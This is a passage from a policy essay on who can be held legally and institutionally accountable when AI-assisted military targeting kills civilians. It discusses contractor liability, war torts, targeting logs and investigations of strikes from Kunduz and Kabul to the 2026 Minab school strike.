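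Even a state that reviewed such software might approve it too easily. A program that is wrong about one building in ten can be used lawfully if an officer checks every result. The reviewer could reasonably approve it on that assumption, but a commander could later cut the check to 20 seconds without asking for another review. A supplier might also retrain the program every few months, and it is uncertain how large a change makes a weapon "new".

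Reviewers also need access to the product. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, warns that when companies own the software, the military struggles to inspect targeting algorithms for biases that lead it to mistake civilians for military targets. It reports that in 2025 the US Army called a battlefield communications system from two contractors a "black box" because nobody could tell whether unauthorised users could access its data. The army has apparently reduced that problem since. Reviewers who can't see inside a program can still test it, but only on the cases they think of.

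Article 36 makes each state responsible for carrying out its own review, and states rarely publish the results. No outside body checks whether a state has done the review properly. A reviewer who approved a bad program would have contributed to the harm, and might have known the program was bad, but would therefore answer to the ministry that wanted it.

### What a victim would have to prove against a company

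Plaintiffs in a civil suit have to prove less than prosecutors do. The relatives of someone killed would typically have to show that the company owed a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused the death. Almost no one can be convicted at the ICC for carelessness alone. In most American civil cases, the relatives need only show that their claim is more likely than not to be true.

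Human Rights Watch (2015) concluded that most victims would find it difficult to sue the user or manufacturer of an autonomous weapon, even in a working legal system. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, said in an interview for *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?* (Davey, 2016) that the American military could sue a supplier over a bad product but that a person wrongly targeted has "no real legal recourse". Both assessments predate 2026, when the US Supreme Court changed the law in two directions.

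In April, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) made it easier to sue military contractors. Fluor provided services at Bagram, then the largest American base in Afghanistan. A worker it supervised was secretly with the Taliban. He built a bomb on the base with tools he didn't need for his job, and in 2016 he killed five people with it. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who confronted him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The army's investigation held Fluor primarily responsible because the company had failed to supervise the man as its contract required.

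Lower courts rejected Hencely's suit under a rule that protected contractors from claims arising out of combat activities, even if they had disobeyed the military. Six of the nine justices overturned that rule and held that a contractor has a defence if the government directed it to do what the suit challenges. Three justices dissented, warning that such trials would let juries judge wartime decisions and let companies demand secret documents and cross-examine commanders.

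The majority relied on the reasoning of an older case, *Boyle*, about a Marine pilot who drowned in a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outward. Under *Boyle*, the maker of military equipment is protected from a claim about its design if three conditions hold:

1. The government approved precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about the dangers involved.

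The *Boyle* court contrasted the hatch with an air conditioner. If the government's contract specifies only cooling capacity, the maker can add a safety feature and can be sued for leaving it out.

Targeting software could fall on either side. Suppose the army orders a program that finds at least 95 per cent of enemy ammunition stores and leaves the training data to the company, which uses hardly any pictures of clinics. This is like the air conditioner, because the company could have met the contract and also trained the program properly. Now suppose the company warned officers in writing that lowering the threshold for calling something a target would put more civilian buildings on the list, and they told it to lower the threshold anyway. That is closer to the hatch, and the company would probably be protected. The family couldn't sue the government instead, because federal law preserves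 the government's immunity from claims arising from its forces' combat activities.

The third condition gives companies a reason to disclose what they know. The data engineer's employer would have trouble using the defence if it hid the weakness. Sending the army a memo about it would protect the company better and prove that somebody in the army had known. A rule that shields the company could therefore make it easier to hold an officer accountable, provided the body judging the officer can read the memo.

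No court has yet applied these cases to a targeting program, and the clinic family's position would be weaker than Hencely's. Hencely was an American soldier suing a company that broke the military's rules, while the family would be suing over a strike that a commander approved. The company would argue that the strike was the military's own decision, and the Court left room to protect such decisions. The government could also try to keep the evidence out of court as a state secret.

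In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court closed a different route. Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China suppresses, accused the American company Cisco of building surveillance technology that helped the Chinese government find and detain them. They relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims for violations of international law. The Court ruled that judges may not create new claims under that statute. It also ruled that the Torture Victim Protection Act, a newer law that allows suits against torturers, doesn't cover those who aid them.

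The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance describes the decision as largely ending such suits against companies whose products helped foreign governments abuse human rights. If an American firm sold targeting software to a foreign army that used it to massacre civilians, the survivors couldn't use the 1789 statute to sue the firm as an accomplice. They might still try to sue for ordinary negligence or bring a case in another country.

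### Suppliers in court and their terms of use

No strike victim appears to have sued a supplier of military AI so far. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, brought the most prominent case of 2026. It had insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Trump administration then declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred it from government contracts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026). Anthropic challenged the decision, and in August a federal court found the Pentagon's retaliation illegal, as Ehsan (2026) reported in *A Judge Just Called This Pentagon AI Ban Illegal*.

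Human rights groups tried to get the judge to consider civilians as well. In March, the Abolitionist Law Center (2026) announced a brief arguing that the military's use of AI to speed up its bombing facilitates war crimes even when the AI is not fully autonomous. It said the Pentagon was using Claude in its campaign against Iran. The Tech Justice Law Project pointed to American criminal law that punishes people who further war crimes. But the case was a dispute between a company and the government, so a ruling for either side would leave open who was responsible for any particular death.

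A supplier's terms may do little for victims, as Anthropic's two conditions show. A program that helps compile a target list for an officer to approve isn't an autonomous weapon, so a ban on autonomous weapons doesn't cover it. The conditions also restrict the customer without making the company liable for anything. If the army breaks them, the company may be entitled to stop supplying it, but the people in the clinic aren't parties to the contract and generally can't enforce it. Commercial software terms typically disclaim the supplier's liability, which creates the barrier Nissenbaum calls ownership without liability.

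A supplier could offer more useful terms by promising to keep a record of every recommendation, report known weaknesses to the program's users, and let its engineers testify to an inquiry. Each promise would give an employee a duty that somebody could later check.

The government can sue a supplier under the False Claims Act. A contractor that knowingly lies about its product can owe three times what the lie cost the government, and an employee who reveals the lie can receive part of the money. A tester whose manager had altered the results might well use that law. But the damages would compensate the Treasury for a bad purchase, and any deaths would matter to the case only as evidence that the program didn't work. An army may also prefer not to sue a supplier whose software it depends on during a war.

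### State responsibility without a guilty person

A state can be responsible for the conduct of its forces without any individual being guilty, or even identified. A claimant has to show that the conduct is attributable to the state and broke one of its obligations. Kumar notes that a government that has violated the law of war owes full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation for the victims.

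Autonomy could in theory complicate the first step. Gaeta, in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, examines theories that treat a strike by an intelligent weapon as the weapon's own act, for both individual criminal responsibility and state responsibility. Crootof (2016), however, argues in *War Torts* that a state is responsible for what its autonomous weapons do, whether they are compared to rifles or to soldiers. State responsibility is even less in doubt when software only advises, since a member of the armed forces approves the attack.

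Showing that the state broke a rule is harder. If an officer makes every feasible check and still hits a clinic, many lawyers would call the attack a tragedy but not a violation. The state is therefore responsible when an officer skips the photograph, even though the ICC would probably acquit that officer, but it may not be responsible for the blameless technical errors Holland Michel describes.

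The claimant also needs a court that can hear the case. Only states can bring cases before the International Court of Justice, so a family depends on its government to take up the claim. Both states must have accepted the court's jurisdiction, and Crootof points out that many powerful states have refused to accept it in general or have withdrawn their acceptance. One country's courts usually can't hear a claim against another country for what its armed forces did in a war.

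### War torts

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation, such as carelessly running someone over. Crootof noticed that international law has war crimes but no well-developed equivalent of torts. She proposed the term "war tort" for a serious violation of the law of war that makes a state responsible. The same attack could be both a war crime and a war tort, but the state could be held responsible for the war tort without proof of a crime.

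Her argument starts from deaths for which no one can be convicted of a crime. She objects to making negligence a war crime because fatal accidents are so common in war that "every commander would be a war criminal". Prosecutors would then choose cases for political reasons or bring none. She thinks the stigma of criminal law should be kept for people who deserve it, and that other deaths should be dealt with through compensation.

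For autonomous weapons, she wants states to pay under strict liability, even if nobody was careless. One reason is that a victim would find it nearly impossible to prove which engineer or officer had failed to take care. The other is that a negligence rule controls how carefully an army acts but not how often. If the army whose software is wrong in 1 per cent of strikes takes reasonable care, it owes nothing under a negligence rule, whether it carries out 1,000 strikes or 4,000. Under strict liability, if each wrongful strike costs $2 million in compensation, it owes $20 million for 1,000 strikes and $80 million for 4,000, which gives it a financial reason to consider whether the extra 3,000 are worth carrying out.

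Crootof's 2016 proposal defines a war tort as a serious violation of the law of war, yet strict liability makes most sense for accidents in which everyone may have obeyed the law. Her later article, also called *War Torts*, removes this tension by proposing that states pay for both lawful and unlawful acts that harm civilians.

The 2016 version is also weak because its strict liability applies only to autonomous weapons. An army could avoid it by having an officer approve each target, even if the officer almost never disagreed with the software. The later version would close that loophole too, because its liability doesn't depend on the kind of weapon used.

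States would have to agree to this, and Crootof suggests a treaty that either sets up a special tribunal or obliges states to let victims sue in national courts. In the meantime, governments create separate bodies for particular wars, such as the proposed claims commission for Ukraine. Crootof (2023), in *Implementing War Torts*, objects that these bodies help specific, politically popular groups, and that a permanent system would reach other victims. But a state that expected to pay more than it received would have little reason to join a permanent system.

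### Payments that admit nothing

States already pay some victims voluntarily. Since 1918, the United States has had a law on damage caused by its forces abroad. Between 2001 and early 2007, it paid about $32 million to people it had injured in Afghanistan and Iraq and to the families of those it had killed. Kumar points out that these *ex gratia* payments (payments made as a favour) are made without admitting wrongdoing and aren't intended to meet the international standard for reparation.

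Crootof's main example involves an early automated weapon system, the Aegis combat system on the American warship *Vincennes*. In July 1988, while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, Aegis, by her account, mislabelled a passenger jet as an F-14 fighter. Other data suggested the aircraft was no threat, but the crew authorised the system to fire, killing all 290 people on Iran Air Flight 655, including 66 children. The United States soon offered to compensate the families. Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice, where the United States disputed the court's jurisdiction. In 1996 the two countries settled for $61.8 million. The United States never admitted fault, and the navy never publicly punished anyone.

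| | Voluntary payment | Reparation under existing law | War tort (2016 proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the claimant must show | Whatever the paying army asks for | A violation by the state's forces | A serious violation, but nobody's carelessness |
| Who decides | The state that pays | A court, if both states accept it | A tribunal or national court under a treaty |
| Does the state accept responsibility? | No | Yes, or a court finds it responsible | Yes, without criminal guilt |
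| Must any individual answer? | No | No | No |

Crootof thinks states refuse to admit fault largely because it sounds like admitting a crime. Iran, for example, had accused the United States of a massacre. She compares this to the clause in the Treaty of Versailles that made Germany responsible for the losses of the First World War. Germans called it the "war guilt clause" and felt humiliated, although it could have been read as a promise to pay for damage. She argues that if international law clearly separated responsibility for a crime from responsibility to pay for damage, governments might accept the second.

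The danger is that compensation will replace blame. Human Rights Watch accepts that civil liability can compensate victims and deter some misconduct, but says it lacks the condemnation of criminal punishment. The deterrent may also be small. The $80 million in the example above is roughly the price of one modern fighter aircraft, and taxpayers would pay it rather than the officer who ordered the extra strikes. A settlement can also end the search for facts. Iran and the United States settled, so no international court ruled on why the *Vincennes* fired.

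Crootof can answer that prosecutors remain free to charge anyone who committed a crime, and that the honest mistakes she describes wouldn't have led to a conviction anyway. That is a good answer about criminal blame but a weaker one about discipline, which an army can choose whether to impose. A ministry that has already paid the family and closed the file may see no need to ask why the officer skipped the photograph. Under the existing law of state responsibility, though, full reparation can include an acknowledgement of the violation or a formal apology, which at least tells the family that the state accepts it did wrong.

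### Institutions and the people inside them

The philosopher Bartek Chomanski argues in *A Moral Bind?* that other philosophers have given too little attention to how real armies assign responsibility, and that the incentives of commanders at every level often make philosophical schemes for assigning it unworkable. A colonel who reports that her unit misused a program may damage her own career, for example, and the general who receives the report may have championed the program. These incentives cast doubt on the blank check of Champagne and Tonkens, in which a senior person accepts responsibility in advance, because an officer might sign it expecting never to be held responsible.

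His argument is about individual responsibility, but it also gives a reason to hold the institution responsible. A state can't escape a claim by transferring the colonel or letting the general retire. After an American military jet on a training flight cut a cable-car line in Italy in 1998 and killed 20 people, Senator Charles Robb wrote that it might never be clear which individual act had caused the accident, but that "ultimate responsibility" clearly lay with the United States.

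However, the same incentives affect how the state responds. Officials decide whether to contest or settle a claim and what to disclose, and some of them may have approved the program. They can spend public money to avoid an embarrassing hearing. Collective responsibility doesn't depend on a commander accepting blame, but the commander still has reasons to hide what happened.

Holland Michel's definition counts the people involved in a use of force. A state isn't one of them, so its liability doesn't by itself enlarge the accountability surface. After Flight 655, the United States paid $61.8 million, but no one was publicly held accountable. A government can pay out of a budget that no one involved in the strike has to defend, without the people who could have prevented the deaths explaining anything. Still, someone who cares mainly about the victims may conclude that the definition is too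 narrow, since the families received something they wouldn't have got from a reprimand.

A state's liability could still make more people answerable if the compensation rules required it. A tribunal could order the state to disclose who set the program's threshold, who approved its use and what the supplier had told them. International law also provides for states to guarantee that they won't repeat a violation. After a strike on a clinic, a named official could be required to sign that guarantee and certify that someone had corrected the program. If the same program then selected another clinic, that official would already have had a duty to prevent it, and the signed guarantee would show that they had been warned.

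## Whether records and investigations lead to consequences

A tribunal can find out who set a program's threshold only if someone recorded it. Supporters of military AI often cite record-keeping as an advantage, since software can store each step as it happens, while people have to rely on memory. DKI APCSS argues that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, and that AI-enabled systems can record what information people considered and which options they rejected. It says these records could strengthen accountability by supplying the evidence needed to hold a commander responsible.

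If that is right, automation could make it easier to show what people did and knew, even as it makes errors harder to notice. But someone still has to read the evidence and act on it, and armies rarely did either after the wrongful strikes of the past decade.

### What a log would have to hold

Suppose a program recommends striking a building that has been a clinic for a year, and a captain approves. A useful log of that decision might look like this:

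| Entry | Invented record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input data and date | Photograph 14 months old; phone calls up to yesterday | Could anyone have known? |
| Model version | Version 4.2, installed 9 days ago | Which engineers and testers contributed? |
| Recommendation | Ammunition store, strike | What did the program contribute? |
| Confidence | 91%, with a listing threshold of 85% | How much doubt could the captain see? |
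| Warnings shown | "Photograph over 90 days old", shown 10:41:07, dismissed 10:41:09 | Did the captain have a reason to check? |
| Approval | Captain A, 10:41:26, no evidence opened | Who approved, and did they use the chance to check? |

The photograph was taken before the clinic existed, so it could not have shown patients there. The captain received a warning about the photograph's age, dismissed the warning in two seconds and approved the strike 17 seconds later. If a standing order required a photograph less than 90 days old, the log would also help prove that the captain broke a rule. A disciplinary board could still decline to take up the case, whatever the log contains.

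The log looks damning for the captain, but it omits the conditions the captain was working under. Perhaps the same warning appeared on 290 of 300 folders, and a colonel wanted all 300 finished in an eight-hour shift, which allows 96 seconds each. Software records clicks automatically, but a colonel's spoken order may leave no record. The person with the least power could then be the only one whose conduct an investigator can reconstruct, which is how a moral crumple zone forms. To avoid that, the army would have to log the workload, any waived checks, and who set the 85 per cent threshold.

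### What logs leave out

A log can record a score of 91 per cent without explaining how the program reached it. Marta Bo told the Asser Institute that targeting systems have well-known problems with explainability and auditability, which could seriously hamper an investigation. An army can partly solve this problem by saving the program and its inputs. Investigators could then rerun version 4.2 with a recent photograph to see whether the old one had raised the score, though this wouldn't reveal the program's reasoning. The test works only if somebody kept version 4.2, and a supplier that updates its product every few months may not have.

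Someone might also alter the log. Bo mentions audit trails based on blockchain, which links entries so that later changes can be detected. This would make it hard to erase the captain's dismissed warning unnoticed, but it wouldn't help with an order that nobody entered.

Secrecy is a more ordinary obstacle. A court martial can use classified evidence, but victims' relatives, journalists and most legislators, who are often the ones pressing for an inquiry, can't read it. The journalist Azmat Khan had to sue to obtain parts of an American investigation into a 2021 drone strike in Kabul, according to *Khan v. U.S. Department of Defense* by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. She published her findings in January 2023, about seventeen months after the strike.

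Traceability alone isn't accountability, because even a complete log that anyone may read accomplishes nothing if nobody acts on it. An institution can also impose consequences based on a thin record if it has a strict rule and is willing to enforce it. DKI APCSS gives the example of a navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her ship has a negligent collision. The navy relieves her of command without having to trace the error to anything she did that night, because its regulations make her responsible for the ship, although she may feel that she is being punished for someone else's mistake.

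DKI APCSS concludes that any accountability gap around AI results from institutional choices, deliberate or negligent, and isn't inherent in the technology. The American strikes of February 2024 offer some support for this.

### The February 2024 strikes in Iraq and Syria

On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on a US base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore was then chief technology officer of Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East. Later that month she told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify where there might be threats. One of the strikes, near the Iraqi town of Al-Qaim, hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away, according to his family. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*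 (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, identified him as apparently the first civilian whose death in an AI-assisted strike the US military has accepted.

The official accounts are short and differ on the number of deaths. CJTF-OIR's *Quarterly Civilian Harm Report* (2024), from the American-led coalition against Islamic State, attributed two civilian deaths to that night's strikes near Al-Qaim and al-Mayadeen in Syria and concluded that the coalition had taken all reasonable precautions. The Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025) counted one death, at Al-Qaim, and didn't explain the difference.

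The reviewers used intelligence reports, imagery, public sources and information from Iraq's foreign ministry. The unit involved interviewed no witnesses and didn't visit the site. The Department of Defense considered its information good because airborne sensors had a clear view of the strike in fine weather. But it published nothing about who had selected the target, what software had contributed, or why a student died beside the target. The department lists six purposes for these assessments, including identifying the causes of civilian harm.

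When Airwars asked whether AI had caused the error, a CENTCOM spokesperson replied that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication" of AI at any point in the targeting process. The spokesperson also said CENTCOM had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 Moore had described. Both statements could be true if the investigators found no sign of AI because nobody had recorded its use, in which case their finding is very weak evidence that AI wasn't involved. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian-harm assessments and reports that the assessments haven't explored the technology used to choose targets.

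Proof that software had proposed the target wouldn't show that the software was at fault. It may have identified the car correctly, and al-Rawi may have walked up to it a minute before the missile arrived. Or it may have mistaken an ordinary car for a military one. Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can drop below 30 per cent in desert like that of western Iraq, so the second possibility was worth checking. An investigator with the dated images and the software's recommendation could probably have told which happened.

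Part of this problem may be easy to fix. By 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which had taken over Project Maven, had a standard label for intelligence products made with AI. If that label stays in the target folder, the next spokesperson should at least be able to say whether AI contributed.

In January 2025, Al-Rawi's family received a letter of condolence that didn't describe the strike or mention any accountability process. His brother said the family had received no payment. The Pentagon hasn't announced any discipline, and it hasn't published enough for outsiders to tell whether anyone did anything that deserved it.

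### Kunduz and Kabul

None of this shows that automation reduced accountability, because armies might have done no better without it. The attack on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz in October 2015 is a useful comparison because people made the main mistakes. The crew of an American gunship, working with special forces on the ground, mistook the hospital for a Taliban-held building about 400 metres away.

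CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* (2016) described an unusually thorough investigation. Three generals from outside Afghanistan led a team that visited the hospital, interviewed more than 65 witnesses and collected over 3,000 pages of evidence. According to the summary, the hospital's correct coordinates were on the no-strike list, but the aircrew had no ready access to that database during the flight. The crew opened fire at about 2:08 a.m. MSF began alerting American officials at 2:19, and the attack ended at 2:38. The investigators judged that several people had done too little in those 19 minutes.

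Investigators identified sixteen service members whose conduct warranted possible discipline. The twelve whose punishments Devitt describes were still in Afghanistan. The others had gone home, where they received written reprimands or admonishments, and boards reviewed whether three aircrew members should keep their flight certification. The American commander in Afghanistan found that some of those involved had broken the law of war and the rules of engagement. Senior commanders still chose administrative measures because the errors were unintentional and faulty equipment had contributed to them. CENTCOM pointed out that a reprimand can limit an officer's promotion, which is a real penalty but a light one for an attack that killed 42 people by the charity's count.

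No one was even reprimanded for the American drone strike that killed three men and seven children in Kabul on 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of the city's airport. Staff had watched an aid worker's car for eight hours and mistakenly concluded that he was about to attack the airport. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarises the findings of the air force's inspector general, who interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved. He found errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes, but no violation of law.

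The Secretary of Defense then asked two senior generals for recommendations, and they proposed changes in procedure but no punishment. In the Department of Defense's *Pentagon Press Secretary John F. Kirby Holds a Press Briefing*, from December 2021, Kirby told reporters that there was "not a strong enough case to be made for personal accountability". He attributed the deaths to a breakdown in process, not to negligence, misconduct or poor leadership. He may have been right, but the full report is classified, so outsiders can't check whether any of the 22 ignored an obvious sign.

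The Pentagon also disciplined nobody for a 2019 airstrike near Baghuz, Syria, that killed dozens of people, including women and children, Baldor reported in *Pentagon press secretary John Kirby holds news briefing*. Its investigators had found procedural mistakes in the strike's aftermath. Kumar sees the same pattern in American inquiries from the 1999 Belgrade embassy bombing to Baghuz. They looked at the rules of engagement, didn't investigate the strikes as possible war crimes, and led to discipline in only a few cases.

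### The Pentagon's civilian-casualty files

Famous strikes may not be typical. The best evidence on ordinary strikes comes from Khan (2021), *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*. The New York Times used information requests and lawsuits to obtain 1,311 of at least 2,866 military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018.

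The military judged 216 of the 1,311 reports credible, meaning that an American or coalition strike had more likely than not caused civilian casualties. None of the assessments included a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action, and only one noted a possible breach of the rules of engagement. Reviewers recommended a full investigation in fewer than 12 per cent of the credible cases and interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two of them. In many cases, the command that had approved the strike also assessed it.

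In Ramadi in 2015, American forces watched a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into a fighting position and bombed the building. A review later found that the object was a child. Presumably the military could have identified who watched the video and who described the object.

The files are limited evidence of impunity. An assessment is an early step, mainly meant to establish whether civilians were harmed, and a commander could have disciplined someone later without adding it to the file. The Times also received fewer than half of the known assessments. Still, full investigations were so rarely recommended that discipline was likely in few cases. A CENTCOM spokesman told Khan that an honest mistake, made with the best available information, isn't in itself cause for discipline. That is close to Heller's point about human mistakes, but the military had seldom investigated thoroughly enough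 to know how honest a mistake was or how much care had been taken.

Its more recent disclosures aren't much fuller. The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, accepted in its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) that three strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed 153 civilians. It interviewed no witnesses, citing the danger of the area, and judged condolence payments inappropriate in all three cases. The report's table lists 68 dead and 47 injured at Saada, but its text reverses the figures. If the text is correct, the three strikes killed 132 civilians. The department doesn't say whether anyone was disciplined or whether software helped choose the targets.

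### Israeli investigations since 2023

The Israeli military sends most suspected war crimes in Gaza to an internal fact-finding body, which assesses each incident before military lawyers decide whether to open a criminal investigation. The army's guidelines allow 30 days for an initial assessment. +972 Magazine's *Israel’s military ‘justice’ system is working exactly as intended*, by a staff member of the human rights group Yesh Din, reports that the army referred at least 1,456 incidents to this body between October 2023 and the end of July 2024. Drop Site News' *There Have Only Been 3 Criminal Indictments Against Israeli Soldiers* reports that the body had completed 11 of them by mid-August 2024. Two years later it had completed about 150, roughly a tenth.

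Only four of the assessed incidents are known to have led to a criminal investigation. Military police opened at least 72 other investigations directly, often over looting or the treatment of detainees. Yesh Din counts two resulting convictions for offences against Palestinians, neither of them over an airstrike. One was for abusing detainees and the other for looting.

A separate count by the monitoring group Action on Armed Violence covers 52 cases reported in English-language media up to June 2025. The Independent's *88% of Israeli war crimes investigations end without charges, watchdog says* described 88 per cent of them as closed without charges or findings of wrongdoing. Firstpost instead reported that one case led to a conviction, five led to disciplinary action, seven were closed with no fault found and 39 remained unresolved. So the army had cleared its troops in about 13 per cent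 of cases and reached no result in 75 per cent, which suggests that delay was a bigger obstacle than acquittal.

On 1 April 2024, Israeli drones hit three vehicles of the aid group World Central Kitchen and killed seven people. The charity said it had coordinated the convoy's movements with the army, and the vehicles had its logo on their roofs. *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab* (Frankel and Magdy, 2026) recounts that the army soon removed two officers from their positions and reprimanded three others. The general in charge of the Southern Command was among those reprimanded. In August 2026 the army announced that it wouldn't open a criminal investigation. It acknowledged "serious failures" in how its forces had concluded that Hamas operatives were in the vehicles, but found no reasonable suspicion of a crime. In a joint statement published by the Australian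 Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, ministers of countries whose citizens had died called the decision shameful and objected that it came without further explanation.

The Israeli army opened a criminal investigation into the killing of 15 paramedics and rescue workers in Rafah in 2025. It had first claimed that their vehicles approached without headlights or emergency signals, but withdrew that account after phone footage showed clearly marked ambulances with their lights flashing. It also ended a deputy commander's posting and put a formal note on a brigade commander's record, according to Israel Hayom (2026). The footage probably had more effect because the army didn't control it. An army that holds the only copy of a targeting log faces less pressure to correct its account.

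The figures since 2023 are an imperfect baseline for accountability without automation, because Israeli forces reportedly used programs such as Lavender in the same war, and the public figures don't separate strikes that relied on them. Yesh Din's figures for nearly a decade before October 2023 are a better baseline. Of 664 Gaza incidents referred to the fact-finding body, 41 led to criminal investigations and one to a conviction. A tank commander who had authorised the shooting of a farmer received 30 days of military work.

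### Unidentified people or inaction

In the best-known cases, people did go unpunished, but not because of any difficulty in identifying them. Better records might help a great deal in cases where that is the reason.

| Case | Were the people involved identified? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kunduz, 2015 | Yes, sixteen | Administrative penalties, no criminal charges |
| Kabul, 2021 | Yes, 22 gave evidence | No discipline |
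| World Central Kitchen, 2024 | Yes, at least five | Two removed, three reprimanded, no criminal investigation |
| Credible cases in the US files, 2014–18 | Few full investigations | No discipline recorded |
| Al-Qaim, 2024 | Not disclosed | No discipline reported |

Identifying suspects doesn't guarantee a trial, even when the allegation is deliberate abuse. Israeli prosecutors charged five reservists with abusing a detainee and later dropped the case. Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian newspaper, attributes the decision to the complainant's return to Gaza before he could testify, while +972 Magazine stresses the political backlash in Israel.

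In the ordinary American cases, hardly anyone tried to find out who was at fault. The strike cells kept chat logs and video that could have helped identify those people, but nobody can be sure how many a full investigation would have identified.

Suppose the military fully investigated 25 of the 216 credible cases, investigators identified a responsible person in 80 per cent of those, and commanders disciplined one in ten of the people identified. Two people would be disciplined. Perfect logs would raise identification to 100 per cent and the number disciplined to 2.5. If the military kept its old records but investigated all 216 cases, it would discipline about 17 people. The 80 per cent and one-in-ten rates are invented, but better logs can't lead to much more discipline while so few cases are investigated.

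Inaction isn't always a failure, either. Kirby explained the inaction over Kabul by saying that nobody had been negligent, and an army shouldn't punish blameless people just because the deaths were terrible. A machine's records could help test such a claim, and would support it if they showed no sign of trouble. Logs might also reduce the work of a full investigation enough to make it routine. But officers who expect a log to end their careers have a reason to turn it off or keep important conversations out of it.

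Mistaken strikes already almost never led to criminal punishment, so any loss of accountability from automation would have to come mainly from fewer lesser penalties, such as the reprimands and removals that followed the Kunduz and World Central Kitchen strikes.

### A comparison that would settle the question

Testing whether automation changes any of this would require comparing wrongful strikes in which software helped choose the target with wrongful strikes in which it didn't. The two groups would need similar planning times, death tolls and publicity. Planning time matters because a planned attack on a building leaves more documents than a strike ordered in minutes, whatever software the staff used.

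Comparing accountability from one year to another would be risky, because policies change too. Kumar cites a ProPublica investigation which found that the Pentagon under Hegseth had dismantled 90 per cent of its teams for reducing civilian harm, so a fall in accountability after 2025 could have little to do with AI. It would be better to compare units, since they received Maven at different times. If accountability fell in units that had just adopted Maven but held steady in those still waiting for it, the software would be a likelier cause.

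Discipline is too rare to be the only measure. If commanders disciplined someone after 5 per cent of ordinary wrongful strikes and 2.5 per cent of automated ones, researchers would need about 900 strikes of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The Times found only 216 credible cases in its files. Researchers could also record whether investigators named the person who selected the target and established what that person had seen. If investigators did both in 80 per cent of ordinary cases and 60 per cent of automated ones, about 80 strikes of each kind would be enough.

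An army could test part of this question by planting errors in an exercise. It could give some investigators the full software log and others only the paperwork that a unit without the software would have produced. If those with the log identified the careless people more often and accused fewer careful ones, this would be good support for the claim that automation improves accountability, at least by providing better evidence. The army could then send both groups' findings to real disciplinary boards to see whether they would act. If the boards imposed no more penalties with the log than without it, the obstacle would be the boards or the rules they apply.

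To make this comparison for real strikes, researchers would first have to sort them by whether software had contributed. Nobody inside or outside the Pentagon can do that as long as CENTCOM has no way of knowing whether software contributed to a particular strike.

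## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, an American missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, 123 of them children. Central Command couldn't say whether software had contributed to the 2024 strike that killed a student at Al-Qaim, but officials and journalists have described many of the decisions behind the Minab strike. Most of the officials are unnamed, and their accounts partly conflict.

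### The morning of the attack

The war began on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran, so the pupils were in class. According to The American Prospect's *Negligence in Action* (2026), the first airstrikes came at 9:45 a.m., staff were reportedly contacting parents by 10, and a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the school just under an hour later. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were present, most of them girls aged 7 to 12, and that three missiles hit the compound in quick succession. Bloomberg later counted two on the school and its grounds.

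Several early death tolls were higher than the UN figure. *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (Boothby, 2026) gave 168, and other accounts ranged from 165 to 175. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reported that the local prosecutor counted 156 dead. He listed 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician, though these add up to 155.

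The school stood beside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, and American missiles were hitting the base that morning. The building had belonged to the base until 2016, according to Prospect's *The weekly constitutional*. The article notes that public sources could have shown the separation, and it describes the school as the thirteenth target selected. The missile apparently hit the building it was aimed at. Rona concluded in March that somebody had deliberately chosen the building, and the UN mission agreed in September, though whoever chose it may not have known it was a school. The mission complained that nobody had checked properly.

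Boothby also asks why Iran had a school next to a military base, and Amnesty International (2026) urged the Iranian authorities to do what they could to move civilians away from military sites. Both points are fair, but an attacker still has to check its targets even when the defenders have been careless with their own civilians.

### From an old record to an approved target

*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) traces the mistake to an intelligence record that staff hadn't adequately updated after the site changed. The data reportedly came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. If Prospect's date for the change is right, the agency had about ten years to correct the data.

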